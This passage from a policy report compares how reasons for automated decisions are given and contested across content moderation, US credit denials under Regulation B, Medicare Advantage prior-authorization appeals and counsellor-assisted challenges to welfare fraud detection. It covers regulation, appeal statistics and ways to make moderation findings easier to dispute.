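| An allowed post with none of the three concepts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| An allowed post that quotes an insult to condemn it | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the platform listed only the concepts that contributed, the first comparison would give the user two true findings and omit the false one. The second would give only the finding the user needs to dispute, but it would also suggest that excuse to a user who meant the insult.

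A platform that uses three concepts can show all of them, but dozens of adjectives, as in the classifier that Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues built, are too many for a readable notice. The platform then has to choose which to show. Near-synonyms would make the selection worse, because a method that divides a shared effect among "derogatory", "degrading" and "belittling" could rank each of them below a less important adjective that has no synonyms.

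### What US rules require in late 2026

Under Regulation B, a lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score, because those reasons are too vague. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", although the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a scoring system used the age of the applicant's car, the lender has to say so in the notice, even if the connection to creditworthiness is unclear.

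This is more explicit about faithfulness than anything in the DSA. By that standard, Facebook's stock sentence in the EU database would probably be too vague.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these duties to AI in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It said lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a later circular, the CFPB said that ticking a reason on its sample form isn't enough if that reason doesn't accurately describe the decision. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

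The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation of the regulation but left the regulation in place. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) say that companies still have to follow the law and that people can still sue. The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, but the three main changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern the notice of reasons. One eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. An applicant may therefore learn which factor led to the denial but have less chance of challenging the lender's use of it. Two organisations sued over the amendments in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents them.

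Bank supervisors have also published a framework for examining AI. The advocacy group Better Markets complains that the framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (reported in NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

Colorado will require more than a list of reasons. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). With all the data, the applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' example could find the wrong utilization figure even though the notice left it out. The equivalent in moderation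 would be a complete list of concept values and the post as the system received it, including any images or earlier comments it used.

### Finding and correcting errors in credit records

One of the original purposes of these notices was to correct mistakes. According to a 1976 Senate report that the CFPB quotes, applicants would be able to use the reasons to correct the mistake when a lender had acted on misinformation.

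The reasons for a denial and the record behind it often come from different organisations. The sample denial notice, which CustomsMobile reproduces, tells applicants that they can get a free copy of their credit report within 60 days and dispute errors with the agency that compiled it. It adds that the agency played no part in the decision and can't explain it. An applicant may therefore have to match the lender's reason to an entry in the agency's report, get that entry corrected and then return to the lender.

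The applicant's rights can also depend on how the lender obtained the data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example. If a consumer report contributed to the denial, the lender has to name the company that supplied the report.

In a US Federal Trade Commission study of credit report accuracy, consumers reviewed their own reports with a trained helper and disputed the errors they found. Some of the resulting corrections changed their credit scores. A follow-up study returned to people whose disputes had left something unresolved, and many of them still believed that the information was wrong. This is good evidence that people can find real errors when they see the whole record and have help. But the participants started from the full report rather than a denial notice, so it doesn't show that a few stated reasons would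 have led them to the same errors.

We can't answer that question from complaint numbers either. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed the increase on abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). These totals cover every kind of complaint, and they could rise because of more errors, more awareness or more mass-produced complaints. Platforms could receive mass-produced appeals too. If a notice always lists "quoted to condemn: no", someone could easily circulate a template appeal that disputes this, and reviewers would have to pick out the users who really had quoted an insult to condemn it.

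### Health insurance denials

US insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. The most detailed figures are for Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover about half the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed (KFF, 2026, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*). About 380,000 appeals were therefore at least partly successful, while nobody contested about 3.6 million denials.

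The health policy organisation KFF has since collected 2025 figures from the largest insurers' websites, in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

| Type of plan, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people with low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
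| Affordable Care Act Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The fall from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 in Medicare Advantage may at least partly reflect differences in how the figures were calculated, rather than less successful appeals. The 2024 figure pools all appeals, so insurers that receive more of them count for more. CVS had the highest appeal rate that year, at 19.9%, and overturned more than 90% of the denials people appealed. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals for 2025, so KFF weighted insurers by enrolment. The 2025 figure also covers only standard requests, not urgent ones.

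Both figures have the same selection problem as platform reversal rates. They may also include many decisions that were reasonable at the time. KFF notes that a reversal can mean the original request lacked a required document. In that case, the doctor has supplied new evidence without showing that the insurer misread what it first received.

Specific reasons could help a great deal in contesting health insurance denials. If the insurer says that a test result is missing, the doctor can send it, but a denial that says only "not medically necessary" leaves the doctor to guess what the insurer wants. Insurers don't have to publish appeal outcomes by the reason for the denial, so the public figures can't show whether clearer reasons lead to more appeals or more successful ones.

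A rule that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires insurers to give specific reasons for prior authorization denials, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. Comparing appeals before and after the rule might provide some evidence on whether specific reasons help people contest denials, but the deadline for standard decisions in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care fell from 14 days to 7 at the same time. Marketplace plans kept their old deadline, so they would be a cleaner test. Even there, the percentage of appeals overturned wouldn't show whether more people had appealed, so researchers would need the number of appeals and, ideally, the text of the denials.

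What happens after a failed appeal may matter as much as the stated reason. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage plans to check their denials more carefully at the first appeal. That could explain why they overturn more of them, though the markets differ in other ways too. Platforms have no similar pressure, because users must take a dispute to an outside body themselves and few do.

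Insurance is a closer comparison for moderation than credit is, because "medically necessary" is partly a judgement. *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that individual Medicare Advantage insurers denied between 0.4% and 23% of requests for skilled nursing care. These plans aren't supposed to be more restrictive than traditional Medicare. Differences among patients may explain some of the range, but insurers probably also interpret the criteria differently. The comparison is limited because many insurance appeals are argued by a doctor who knows the patient and the criteria, and most people who lose a post have no such help.

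### Counsellors who help people contest welfare decisions

Some welfare recipients can turn to a social counsellor. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. The researchers analysed what information counsellors needed, turned those needs into requirements, and then designed and evaluated a rough version of the interface and a more finished one.

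The counsellors cared most about procedural information and being able to explore the model's predictions interactively. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel reading them. Explanations helped counsellors identify possible grounds for a challenge and talk to the client. Conversational explanations also let them ask follow-up questions, which a fixed notice doesn't allow.

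The interface could help a counsellor challenge a prediction, but contesting the administrative decision still involved the client and the welfare agency. Schmude and colleagues conclude that human intervention remains crucial. A counsellor with better access to the model still can't reverse the agency's decision, just as a user who spots the wrong concept in a moderation rationale still needs a reviewer to act on it. The findings concern what counsellors needed and how well a design served them, so they don't show that more wrongly accused people would win.

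Huang and Grote, who proposed case workers for a similar role, also suggest extending model cards (short documents about a model's type and performance) to help people find useful questions to ask. They accept that cost, privacy and efficiency could weigh against their proposals. Cost is a serious obstacle in moderation because no platform could pay a counsellor to spend an hour on every removed post, though that may be worthwhile for a welfare claim. Organisations that already support affected users could use such an interface for suspended accounts or for a group of similar removals.

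### Documents and judgements

The main difference between these fields and moderation is in what can prove a finding wrong.

| Finding | What could disprove it |
|---|---|
| "Utilization is 90%" | A statement from the card company |
| "Treatment is not medically necessary" | Medical records and a doctor's argument |
| "Names a protected group" | The text of the post and the policy's definition |
| "Not quoted to condemn" | A persuasive reading of the post, sometimes with outside context |

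A lender and an applicant can agree in advance on what would settle a dispute about utilization, but a dispute about "dehumanising" can't be handled that way because two careful reviewers may read the same comparison differently. Similarly, in Bogani and colleagues' experiment, correcting concepts helped with visible features of birds but not with judgements about emails. High success rates for documented corrections in another field would therefore be a poor guide to how often users could overturn an evaluative finding.

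Platforms could make some findings easier to check by splitting them. "Quoted to condemn" combines the claims that the words are someone else's and that the user disapproves of them. For the bus post, a notice could list "attributes the words to another speaker: no" and "criticises those words or the people who accepted them: no". The user could disprove the first by pointing to "a man on the bus called". The reviewer would still have to use judgement on the second, but the question would be narrower.

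Splitting wouldn't help with a concept like "dehumanising", where the dispute may be about what the word covers. In that case the user needs the platform's definition and examples of posts that do and don't meet it, much as a doctor needs the insurer's criteria.

Moderation has one practical advantage over credit, because a reviewer who has the whole post can decide the appeal without waiting for another organisation to correct its records.
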